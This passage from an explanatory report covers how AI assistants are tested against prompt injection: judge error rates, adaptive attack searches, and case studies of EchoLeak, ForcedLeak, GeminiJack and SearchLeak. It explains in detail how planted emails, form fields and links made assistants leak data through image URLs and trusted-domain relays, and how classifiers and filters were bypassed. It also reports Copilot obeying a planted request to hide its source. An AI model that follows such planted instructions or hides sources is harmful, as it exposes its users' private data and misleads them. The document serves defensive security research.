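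Lee and colleagues show that the correction works even if the labelled sample and the test have different proportions of failures, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Attacks can change both of these rates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four specialised judges with human labels on responses that open models gave under attack. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so a panel of them isn't a reliable remedy.

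That figure probably understates accuracy in ordinary testing. The researchers labelled only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. But the flagged responses are the ones that determine a low failure rate, so the finding still matters for a release gate.

Repeated attempts make false alarms much worse. With 95% specificity, a judge that examines 100 safe responses will flag at least one of them more than 99% of the time:

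1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

If a single flagged response counts as a successful attack, almost every persistent attack will appear to work. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relied on heavy repetition had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each attack instead of stopping at the first. A person could then read those responses before the release decision.

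A judge can also make two equally safe versions look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more failures in one system and raises more false alarms in the other. A new model with a different writing style could have this effect in a release comparison, so the team should recheck the judge on a sample from the new version.

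*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. The document does not cover red teaming, but the advice applies there at least as strongly. When scoring whether the assistant took an action, a simple rule that checks whether a record changed avoids most scoring errors.

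### Why a large suite keeps raising alarms

Even with a perfect judge, a suite with many tests will often fail by chance. Under the "8 of 10" rule, an assistant that fails each test 10% of the time has a 7% chance of rejection on any one test. With 50 independent tests, the chance that at least one rejects it is:

1 − 0.93⁵⁰ ≈ 97%

Engineers who see an alarm on nearly every change will soon ignore the alarms. They may also rerun a failed test and accept the second result. An assistant that fails 30% of the time has a 38% chance of passing a test that requires 8 successes in 10 runs. Allowing one rerun raises that chance to 62%, and allowing two raises it to 76%. Adding the new runs to the old ones and judging the total avoids inflating the pass rate this way.

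For comparisons between versions, the simplest way to limit false alarms across many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 50 tests and an overall limit of 5%, each test gets 0.1%. Detecting a rise from 2% to 5% then takes about 1,270 runs per version instead of 590. Combining related tests into a few planned comparisons, such as one for each kind of harm, usually takes fewer runs, and the individual results can still be used for diagnosis.

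### A workable schedule

No team can run thousands of tests on every change, and most changes don't need them. Suppose a service-desk assistant can email customers, issue refunds and delete records, all of which are hard to undo. A team could divide the testing as follows, using stored results for the old version.

| When | Tests | Runs and time in sequence | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | The 20 most serious attacks from past findings, five times each | 100 runs, 10 minutes | Block if any forbidden action occurs |
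| Every night | The whole suite of 133 scenarios, ten times each | 1,330 runs, 2.2 hours | Block on any irreversible harm; investigate other failures with additional runs |
| Before release | 300 varied attacks on each irreversible action, and a comparison with the old version on lesser harms | 1,490 runs, 2.5 hours | No irreversible harm, and no significant rise in other failures |

The suite run on every change is meant to catch faults that have fully returned. If an old attack works half the time again, five runs have a 97% chance of exposing it. If it works only one time in ten, five runs have a 41% chance and the ten nightly runs have a 65% chance. Running tests in parallel on several copies of the staging environment would shorten all these times.

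The release suite uses 300 different attacks for each action, because many variants of a few seed attacks would support a much weaker claim. Even so, the 1% bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the suite.

Zero tolerance is reasonable for irreversible actions because a single confirmed failure proves that the action can happen. An 80% pass threshold would ignore that evidence. Test runs without a failure are much weaker evidence that the action can't happen. An assistant that issues a fraudulent refund in one out of 1,000 attacks has a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, but 10,000 hostile tickets would produce about ten fraudulent refunds.

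Testing for much rarer failures soon becomes impractical. For each action, showing that fewer than one attack in 10,000 succeeds would take about 30,000 runs without a successful attack, or 50 hours if run one after another. A deterministic defence, such as requiring an employee to approve every refund, is more practical.

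## Does passing a fixed set of attacks show that an assistant will resist new ones?

Google DeepMind found that stored attacks can be misleading when it trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 but only 18% against Gemini 2.5. The testers then searched for new attacks on Gemini 2.5 itself. In one scenario, where the attacker used a calendar invitation to try to make the assistant leak a passport number, the best new attack succeeded 94.6% of the time.

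The two results for Gemini 2.5 aren't strictly comparable. The 18% is an average over many old attacks and several tools, while the 94.6% is the best result of a search in one scenario. In a similar email scenario, the best new attack succeeded 53.6% of the time. But a real attacker would also use the best attack available. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's resistance if they had tested only the stored prompts.

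An adaptive test, unlike a regression suite, looks for new attacks that work on the current version and revises each one in response to the assistant's defences.

### How a search works

Suppose testers want to know whether a hostile ticket can make a service-desk assistant change a customer's address. They give the goal to an attacking model, which works in a loop:

1. **Propose.** The attacking model writes several tickets.
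2. **Try.** A test program resets the staging environment, submits a ticket and sends the assistant an employee's harmless request.
3. **Score.** A program or another model rates how close the attempt came to the goal.
4. **Revise.** The attacking model studies the best attempts and the assistant's responses, then writes new tickets.

The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the tries run out.

Scoring is the hardest step. If every attempt fails and the score records only success or failure, the attacking model gets no information about which attempts were promising. Shi and colleagues gave partial credit based on how close the assistant's response was to the tool call they wanted. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, had a separate model rate attempts from 1 to 10. A search can also exploit a flawed score. In one of their experiments, the attacker learned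 to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score without revealing a real weakness. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### Twelve defences that had looked strong

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported near-zero attack success rates. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

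The researchers tested many of the injection defences on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. They compared one fixed attack template with a search of up to 800 tries per scenario. The table shows some of the attack success rates.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
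| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting, which marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard, a classifier that looks for injections | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON, which runs the model again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

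The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it couldn't show whether any of the defences helped. Similarly, a suite that every version of an assistant passes can't show whether one version resists attacks better than another.

Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, failed because successful attacks presented the harmful action as a step towards that request. Classifiers missed attacks that read like routine office notes. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

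The comparison does favour the search, because a single template is a weak fixed test and the attacking model had access to the classifiers' confidence scores, which a stranger submitting a ticket wouldn't have. Knowing how the defence works also helps an attacker. With Meta's Llama 3.3 as the underlying model, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it. However, an attacker may be able to buy a subscription to the same assistant and practise on it.

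Adaptive attacks aren't always stronger than attacks developed without the defence in place. Shi and colleagues tried three search methods against eight defences on Gemini 2.0. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks developed against the defended model did at least as well as those developed against the undefended one. In the other eight they did worse, perhaps because the defence gave the search misleading feedback without stopping the best attacks. Testers should therefore also replay attacks they found on less protected versions of the assistant.

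### Results on newer models

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from injections taken mostly from live websites. It tested seven models as browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 tries per task. The last column covers only attacks meant to change something in the application, such as a file or message.

| Model | Original attack | After adaptation | After adaptation: changes to data |
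|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 93% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 94% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95% | 90% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% | 91% |

A company choosing a model by the first column would have picked GPT-5.5 over Claude Sonnet 5, although adaptive attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 on twice as many tasks. Kimi K2 looked almost as safe as GPT-5.5 but turned out to be the most vulnerable of the seven models.

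Some of the increase may come from having 64 tries instead of one. For GPT-5.5, independent repeats of the original attacks would have succeeded on at most about 27% of tasks:

1 − (1 − 0.0049)⁶⁴ ≈ 27%

Revising the attacks must therefore explain much of the rise to 65%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives 73%, so repetition alone could explain its rise.

A model that resists replayed attacks may still fail against new ones. The strongest recent test comes from Google DeepMind, where attacks replayed from a public contest between human testers had succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) then set 16 cooperating agents to attack each of 100 scenarios, with up to 320 tries in all. When the attackers ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the same model resisted as the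 target in 66 scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10, and three open-weight models resisted in one each.

The attacker's ability made a large difference. In the first 150 tries, Gemini 4 Argon resisted attackers powered by older Gemini Flash models in all 100 scenarios, but resisted attackers powered by Argon in only 87. So even passing an adaptive test shows only that an assistant can resist attackers like the one used. If a vendor tests with the same attacking model for years, its scores may improve while its customers become less safe from newer attackers.

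These rates probably overstate the danger to a finished product. Google had turned off the defences outside the model, and the attacks aimed at harmless but irrelevant actions, which a model may resist less than obviously dangerous ones. In a smaller test against Gemini 3.6 Flash with those defences on, a search found successful attacks in 6 of 80 scenarios. That search used a weaker attacker and only 25 tries, so the defences may not fully explain the lower rate.

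The gap between fixed and adaptive results also depends on the defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adapting the attacks raised their average success rate against a range of defences from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model, and by 11.5 percentage points on another. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a low-cost search got past four of five defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks. It did not get past Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against rules outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that an adaptive attack on Progent did no better than the standard one. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time and the standard one 4.2%. That test used a single handmade attack, so it is weak evidence alone, but both results support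 putting important checks outside the model.

### When a search finds nothing

A search for attacks can fail because the assistant is secure or because the attacker is weak. *RAISED* (2026) describes a search that received no positive scores against most of the defended models, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper doesn't count this as evidence of resistance. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports the same problem when two earlier methods for training attackers were used against leading models.

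A sensible check is to run the same search for attacks on a version of the assistant with some defences switched off. If the search still finds nothing, the team needs a better attacker before it can conclude much about the protected version.

People can also succeed where a search fails. Nasr and colleagues compared their search with a contest that attracted more than 500 participants. The search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The comparison was uneven because many people attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. Among the participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

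### What a fresh search costs

Searching for attacks on each new version of an assistant would be practical if a search took only a few tries. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports a median of 24 queries, or tries, per target behaviour. The median is 24 because that is the usual size of the first batch, and more than half of the searches ended there. Up to a third of that batch could be attacks that had worked before. The mean was 161 queries, and the longest search took 5,589.

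REPRO also tried to make bare models produce harmful text, whereas a team testing an office assistant needs an injection to cause a particular action inside a product. Its 100% success rate means that every search continued until the judge model rated it a success. The query counts cover 211 searches, which were only some of the experiments.

Testers should plan around the mean number of queries per behaviour rather than the median, because a few long searches account for much of the total. For 100 behaviours, the mean gives about 16,100 queries, or 27 hours at six seconds each, while the median gives only 2,400, or four hours.

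In experiments by Nasr and colleagues, the median successful search for an injection took between 13 and 110 tries, depending on the model and defence. A failed search uses every try allowed, so a more secure assistant takes longer to test. A team that allowed 320 tries for each of 20 forbidden actions could need 6,400 runs. At six seconds per run, that would take nearly 11 hours in sequence, compared with ten minutes to replay 20 stored attacks five times each.

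Fixed suites are therefore the better choice for checking every change. They also let a team test two versions on the same attacks. Results from adaptive testing are harder to compare because separate searches on the same assistant can vary widely. Outsiders usually can't repeat them, since most researchers withhold their code or attacking models for fear of misuse, according to Kurakin and colleagues.

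A vendor can reduce these problems by keeping the attacking model, starting attacks and number of tries the same for both versions, and by running several searches on each. When it adopts a stronger attacker, it should also retest the old version.

### Making attacks more expensive

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. Since nobody can guarantee that a model will resist every attack, Microsoft argues that developers should try to make attacks cost more than they are worth. To do this, it repeatedly breaks and fixes its models, as it did with the Phi models.

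The argument depends on what an attack costs and how often the attacker can reuse it. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 developing a highly successful attack on an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also tested their attacks on conversations they hadn't used in the search, because an attack that works in many conversations can target many people. If an attacker uses a $10 attack on 1,000 mailboxes, it costs one cent per mailbox. A defence must therefore make the attack cost more than the attacker could gain from all the victims together.

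Newer models seem harder to attack. With the same attacker and 150 tries, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 3 of 100 scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 34 and Gemini 4 Argon in 87. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from repeated rounds of fixes. Raising the limit from 150 to 320 tries also increased the number of scenarios in which attacks on Argon succeeded from 13 to 34.

A single fix may make successful attacks only slightly harder to find. In the calendar scenario, the most successful search method needed 2,160 queries to find its best attack on Gemini 2.5, half as many as on Gemini 2.0. But when the testers also put a warning about private data after the retrieved text, that method's success rate fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. Such a warning could also stop the assistant from sharing information that the user wants it to share.

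OpenAI has automated the rounds of attack and defense. In *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacking model edits a web page or other outside content, and a defending model tries to complete the user's task safely. Training rewards whichever model succeeds, so the defender keeps facing new attacks. The defender could still become good at resisting that one attacker and remain weak against others. For the final test, a vendor would do better to use people or an attacking model that played no part in the training.

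### Hidden and rotating tests

Developers who can read a test may fix only what it checks, as happened with the filter that blocked one phrase in hostile tickets. A separate group can make this harder by keeping some attacks hidden. The group runs them before release and tells the developers the failure rate and the kind of weakness, but not the wording. If an assistant fails 1% of the open tests and 9% of equally difficult hidden ones, the developers have probably tuned it to the open tests.

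Hidden tests gradually lose their value because developers learn something from every result and may need to see the full attack to repair a serious fault. The testers can then move that attack into the open regression suite and write a replacement. Because the new tests may be easier or harder, the testers should also run the assistant's old version on them for comparison. No published study seems to have measured how much replacing tests this way helps against prompt injection.

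A hidden test set should include attacks developed against the current version of the assistant. Google tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts involving five tools that the developers had kept out of its training, but the result was still too favourable because the attacks had been tuned to the older model. Recent attacks from outside the company are also useful. Chen and colleagues recorded when each injection from a live website appeared, so a team could test its assistant on those that appeared after the team finished its defences.

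## What did testing miss in assistants that were already in use?

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that one email from a stranger could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's internal data without any employee clicking on anything. Copilot had several defences against this kind of leak, but the researchers got past all of them. They named the flaw EchoLeak. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, according to *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack (Reddy and Gujral, 2025).

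They later published every step, so the failures are well documented. Microsoft doesn't publish which attacks Copilot resisted in testing before release, so outsiders can only infer that from its defences and how they failed.

### How EchoLeak worked

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the finders' own account. The attack had four stages:

1. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions.
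2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and the retrieval step fetches the email along with internal material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its prompt and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the address, with the data inside it, on its way to the attacker.

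The attack needed no click, but the employee still had to ask Copilot about something close enough to the email's subject for Copilot to retrieve it. The researchers made this more likely by writing a long email divided into sections on common office matters, such as staff induction and leave, and repeating the instructions in each. Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics. Ravia doesn't say how often, so we don't know how many emails a real attacker would have needed.

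The attack could reach anything in Copilot's prompt at that moment, including the earlier conversation and any files that retrieval had fetched.

### How each defence failed

Copilot's first defence was a classifier meant to keep prompt injections from reaching the model. The researchers wrote an email that addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot, and the classifier let it through. Business email is full of instructions to its readers, so a classifier strict enough to block this one would probably block a lot of ordinary email too.

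Ravia adds that there are few good examples of real injections for training such classifiers. If Microsoft tested its classifier mainly on known injections, many of which openly address a model, the classifier could have scored well. In the email contest that Microsoft's researchers helped run that winter, a classifier likewise did worse on the second round's attacks than on the first's.

The second defence was a filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation with several ways to write a link. The filter caught the usual form, in which the address is right next to the link text, but missed another, in which the address appears elsewhere in the answer. A tester who tried only the usual form would have seen the filter remove every link.

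Users still have to click links, so the researchers turned to images, which browsers load automatically. Copilot restricted outside images with the same filter, which had the same gap for images. Testing images as well as links would not have exposed the gap if all the tests used the usual notation.

Microsoft's last defence was a content security policy on Copilot's web page, which lists the domains from which the browser may load images. This defence is deterministic, and it blocked requests to the researchers' server as designed. The researchers therefore searched the permitted domains for a service that would forward a request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it required the employee to accept an invitation first. They then found one in Teams that required no action from her. The browser sent its image request to Teams, as the policy allowed, and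 Teams forwarded the data to the researchers' server. A test that tried to load an image from an unknown domain would have correctly passed, because the policy did block those domains.

The email also contained a request that its reader not refer to it, for compliance reasons. Copilot then did not cite the email as a source, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

### Why separate tests could all pass

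Several imperfect defences look very strong if their failures are independent. Suppose each of four defences stops 95% of the attacks in its own test. The share of attacks that get past all four would be:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.000006

An attacker who can't see which defence stopped an attempt would need about 160,000 tries on average to get past all four. With that information, the attacker can work on one defence at a time and reuse what worked, which takes about 20 tries for each defence, or 80 in total. Aim's researchers worked roughly this way. They could see when Copilot removed a link or the browser refused an image, and they changed only the part that had failed.

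Testing individual defences more thoroughly would have exposed some of these faults. The gap in the link filter was an ordinary bug that an engineer could have found by trying every link form in the Markdown specification, without an attacker or a language model.

The Teams fault was different because each part worked as intended. Copilot's page presumably trusted Teams because both belong to Microsoft. Teams fetched outside addresses to produce previews, according to Reddy and Gujral. Engineers could test the list of trusted addresses and the preview service separately, and both would pass. Somebody had to consider the two together to see that the list let data out of the company.

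Testing the whole assistant at once doesn't reliably solve this, because an early defence can hide faults in later defences. If the classifier blocks the test email, the tester sees no leak and learns nothing about the link filter or the domain list. The request limit in Maiorano's experiment hid a leak in the same way.

Testers can get around this by assuming that the earlier defences have already failed. To test the domain list, they could skip the email and the model, put an image directly into an answer and see where the browser's request ends up. Because the test doesn't involve a model, they don't need to repeat it hundreds of times. The list Ravia published has 29 distinct entries, few enough to examine, although 11 of them allow every subdomain of a domain, and a single domain may host many services. One of the 11 covers all of SharePoint Online, where an attacker can create their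 own site.

Reddy and Gujral write that the defences failed "under modest adversarial pressure". That seems unfair to Microsoft, since the people who found the attack spent about three months on it. The case study relies entirely on public information, and Reddy and Gujral didn't reproduce the attack, so they inferred which measures would have stopped it rather than testing them.

One of those measures is to stop Copilot from reading email from unknown outside senders when it answers questions about internal projects. This would have stopped EchoLeak however the attacker worded the email. But an account manager who wants help answering a new customer's email needs Copilot to read the email and the internal price list together, so this defence would remove one of the product's main uses.

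### From report to fix

Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May, according to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Reddy and Gujral say the fix was completed in May. Microsoft and Aim published on 11 June because Aim had waited for the full repair.

According to Goldman, the whole repair took five months. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told her this was very long for such a flaw. The vulnerability was new, and it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. As far as Ravia knows, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack.

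Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5. The flaw's entry in GCVE (2025), a public catalogue of software flaws, shows that the scores differ because Microsoft judged that an attack could affect systems beyond Copilot and alter some data, and the NVD did not.

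No criminal is known to have used EchoLeak. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and three days after publication the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. Microsoft was probably well placed to check, because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams servers, but its statement doesn't explain how it checked. Victims would have been unlikely to notice a broken image.

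The idea behind EchoLeak was already familiar. The programmer Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, in which a model writes private data into a web address. A routine test suite probably wouldn't have reproduced the whole chain before release, but it didn't need to, because fixing either the link filter or the Teams relay would have broken this version of the attack.

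The faults would also have been easier for Microsoft to find than Aim's three months of research suggest. Aim had to work out how Copilot was built from the outside, while Microsoft's testers could presumably read the code and the list.

### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for building AI agents that work with customer records, had a similar flaw. Noma Security called it ForcedLeak, and its CVSS score was 9.4, according to The Hacker News (2025).

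The attacker entered through Web-to-Lead, a feature that sends submissions from a company's public contact form straight to its sales database. According to Noma's account, which the forum user Nytro (2025) reposted as *ForcedLeak*, the form suited an attack because its description field accepts 42,000 characters. That is far more than fit in the ticket subject lines that Zenity's researchers had to use. When an employee asked the agent to look at the new lead and answer the person's questions, the agent also followed the attacker's instructions in the description. It looked up other leads' email addresses and put them in the URL of an image.

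Salesforce also had a list of trusted domains for images. One domain on the list had expired. Judging by its name, it had belonged to Salesforce's own web-publishing service. Noma bought it for $5, and the browser sent the data there because the domain was still on the list.

Noma may not have needed to buy the domain, because the list also trusted every address under amazonaws.com, where any Amazon customer can run a server. An automatic check for expired domains would have found the fault Noma used but missed this one, which might also have worked. For each trusted domain, testers need to find out whether a stranger could receive what the browser sends there. That would cover expired domains, rented servers and relays such as the one in Teams.

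A plausible release test could have found the rest of the attack. Public forms are the obvious way for strangers to write to a sales database, and Willison (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, called the flaw a classic image leak. In an even simpler first experiment, Noma's researchers asked the agent what colour red and yellow make. It answered, which showed that Salesforce hadn't confined it to sales questions.

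The expired domain is harder to judge, because Noma doesn't say when the registration lapsed. If it lapsed after Agentforce's release, every test before the lapse would have passed. Regression tests that run only when the code changes could also miss it, since a domain can expire without a code change. Only a scheduled check would reliably detect it.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce recovered the domain. It also began enforcing lists of trusted web addresses for its AI products on 8 September, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. Noma published its account on 25 September.

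Unlike Copilot's customers, Salesforce's had to take action themselves. Administrators had to approve every outside domain their agents needed, or parts of the service could stop working. Noma also advised them to search existing leads for suspicious instructions, since a hostile entry could sit in the database until an employee asked about it. The new rule also makes customers responsible for part of the security, because an administrator can approve a domain that later expires, which Salesforce could not detect by testing before release.

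On 14 August Salesforce also began requiring a person's confirmation before Agentforce updated a customer's contact details, according to its *Security Advisories*. Zenity's poisoned tickets had made Einstein overwrite this kind of data, although the notice doesn't mention Zenity. Eleven days later Salesforce extended the rule to eight more actions, including cancelling orders and resetting passwords. Companies that build their own actions have to switch on confirmation themselves. Confirmation probably wouldn't have stopped ForcedLeak, because the data leaked when the browser displayed an answer, which doesn't require confirmation.

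### SearchLeak and the same list a year later

In June 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed another chain of faults in Microsoft 365 Copilot, this time in its Enterprise Search feature. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes the three weaknesses the attack required.

The first weakness was at the entry point, where Copilot treated the search query in a link to its search page as instructions. An attacker could therefore put a prompt in a genuine microsoft.com link, and an employee who clicked it would run that prompt with her own access to mail, calendar and files.

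The second was that Microsoft neutralised dangerous formatting in Copilot's answers only after an answer was complete. The browser displays an answer while Copilot is still writing it, so by then the browser had already requested the image.

The third was the trusted-domain list, which included Bing. Bing's image search fetches a picture from any address it receives, so it passed the data to the attacker as Teams had done in EchoLeak.

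Bing was already on the list that Ravia published in 2025. Anyone who searched that list after EchoLeak for other services that fetch outside addresses would have had good reason to examine an image search engine. Microsoft's repair didn't extend to other faults of the same kind, and the company hasn't said why. It may have examined Bing and missed the feature, or it may have removed only the relay that Aim had reported.

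The entry point also had a precedent in Reprompt, an earlier attack in which Varonis used the same method on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Reprompt didn't affect the enterprise product, and Varonis was surprised that its method later worked there. A shared test library is supposed to prevent a known method from working on another product. If the team behind the enterprise search had replayed the consumer attack, it would probably have found that links could carry instructions.

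The timing fault also shows that a test's result depends on what the judge examines. A judge that read only the finished answer would have passed it because the text was harmless, while a rule that checked for requests to an outside server would have recorded the leak. Varonis recommends making output safe as the browser displays it, not afterwards.

Microsoft's notice of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), lists no exploitation and requires no action from customers. Varonis doesn't say when it reported the flaw, known as SearchLeak, so how long the fix took is unknown. Microsoft rated the flaw critical but gave it a CVSS score of only 6.5, a mismatch that The Next Web also noted.

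The severity scores are a poor guide to which flaw was worse. The NVD gave EchoLeak 7.5, and SearchLeak's 6.5 is lower only because SearchLeak required a click. Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 and SearchLeak at 6.5, a wider gap, because it judged that EchoLeak could reach beyond Copilot and SearchLeak couldn't. Yet both attacks stole data from the same kinds of sources and sent it out through another Microsoft service.

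### GeminiJack and the cases compared

Google's business assistant had a comparable flaw, which Noma called GeminiJack. Noma found it in Gemini Enterprise and a related search product in June 2025 and reported it the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* explains that an attacker could plant instructions in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email, and an employee's routine search would trigger them.

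Google has since fixed the Gemini Enterprise flaw. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reports that Noma regards it as a weakness in the architecture. The entry points are standard for indirect injection, so it would have been reasonable to test the assistant with a malicious shared document before release.

The last row of the table is inference. The others come from the finders, the vendors and press reports.

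| | EchoLeak | ForcedLeak | GeminiJack | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Salesforce Agentforce | Google Gemini Enterprise | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search |
| Entry point | An email | A public sales form | A shared document, invitation or email | A link to a Microsoft page |
| What the employee did | Asked Copilot a question | Asked the agent to handle a lead | Ran a routine search | Clicked the link |
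| What failed | Injection classifier, link and image filter, trusted-domain list | Limits on the agent's tasks, trusted-domain list | Separation of planted instructions from the employee's request | Handling of search queries, timing of the output filter, trusted-domain list |
| CVSS score | 9.3 (Microsoft), 7.5 (NVD) | 9.4 | — | 6.5 |
| Time to fix | Four to five months | About six weeks | Reported in June 2025, since fixed | Fixed by 4 June 2026 |
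| Customer action | None | Add trusted domains, check old leads | — | None |
| Test that might have caught it | Every link notation, and a search for relays on the list | A hostile form entry, and scheduled checks of the list | A hostile shared document | Reprompt's method, with a check on outgoing requests |

In three of the four cases, the last defence was a list of trusted domains. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both sent data out through a trusted service that fetched outside addresses, while ForcedLeak used an expired domain. Because Microsoft's list contained more than one such service, testers who only replayed EchoLeak's route through Teams would have missed SearchLeak's route through Bing. The problem persists. One of the three Copilot flaws disclosed in December 2026 by Cato AI Labs, as Aim's research group is now called, again leaked data through images.

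### What the public cases leave out

These flaws became public because outsiders found, reported and wrote about them. Faults that a vendor's own testers catch before release are usually not made public, so nobody can calculate from these cases how often testing fails. Suppose one vendor's tests catch 95 of 100 faults and another's catch 5 of 10. If outsiders find and publish all the rest, each vendor has five public flaws, even though the first vendor's tests missed 5% of its faults and the second's missed 50%.

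The choice of products is also skewed toward widely used assistants. Aim, Noma and Varonis all sell protection against attacks like these, so they have a commercial reason to study popular products and publish dramatic results. Copilot may appear twice in the table only because it attracts so much attention. An assistant in a little-known accounting program could have the same faults without any researchers looking for them.

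Many official records contain too little for testers to learn from. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) reproduces the October 2025 record of another Copilot flaw. Microsoft gave the flaw the same severity ratings as EchoLeak, including that an attack needs no user interaction. But the record's one-sentence description doesn't say how the attacker got in or which defence failed.

For another flaw in 2026, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* says that the company has fully mitigated the problem and customers don't need to do anything. That may be enough for customers, but an engineer at another company couldn't write a test from it. Salesforce's list of advisories for 2025 doesn't include ForcedLeak by name.

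A vendor could estimate what its tests miss without waiting for outsiders to publish. Ecologists count animals by catching two samples and seeing how many individuals turn up in both, and testers can treat faults the same way. Suppose two teams search the same preview version separately. One finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first team has found two-thirds of the second team's faults, so its 20 are probably about two-thirds of the total:

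20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the two teams have found 25 different faults, which leaves an estimated total of about five undiscovered. This estimate will be too low if both teams tend to overlook the same things. For example, two teams that each checked Copilot's defences one by one would both have missed the relay through Microsoft Teams, and their figures would not have revealed the omission.

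## Why does an assistant behave differently in production, and how is that caught?

An assistant in production works with data its testers never saw, for people who don't think like testers, and often on much longer tasks. The vendor may also have changed it since the last full test, and some models can distinguish tests from real work. For any of these reasons, a version that passed every release check can still fail in a customer's account.

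### Customers' data, permissions and connectors

A staging environment usually has one set of invented records and one set of permissions, while each customer has its own. Zenity's attack on Salesforce Einstein, for example, worked only where an administrator had added an optional tool for updating contacts, so tests on the standard setup would have missed it.

Connectors, which link an assistant to other programs such as a file store or a calendar, multiply the configurations to test. If customers can switch ten connectors on or off, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, too many to run a full test suite on each. But many faults need only two parts to interact, and six well-chosen configurations cover every on-off combination of any two connectors. Those six may miss a fault that needs three particular connectors.

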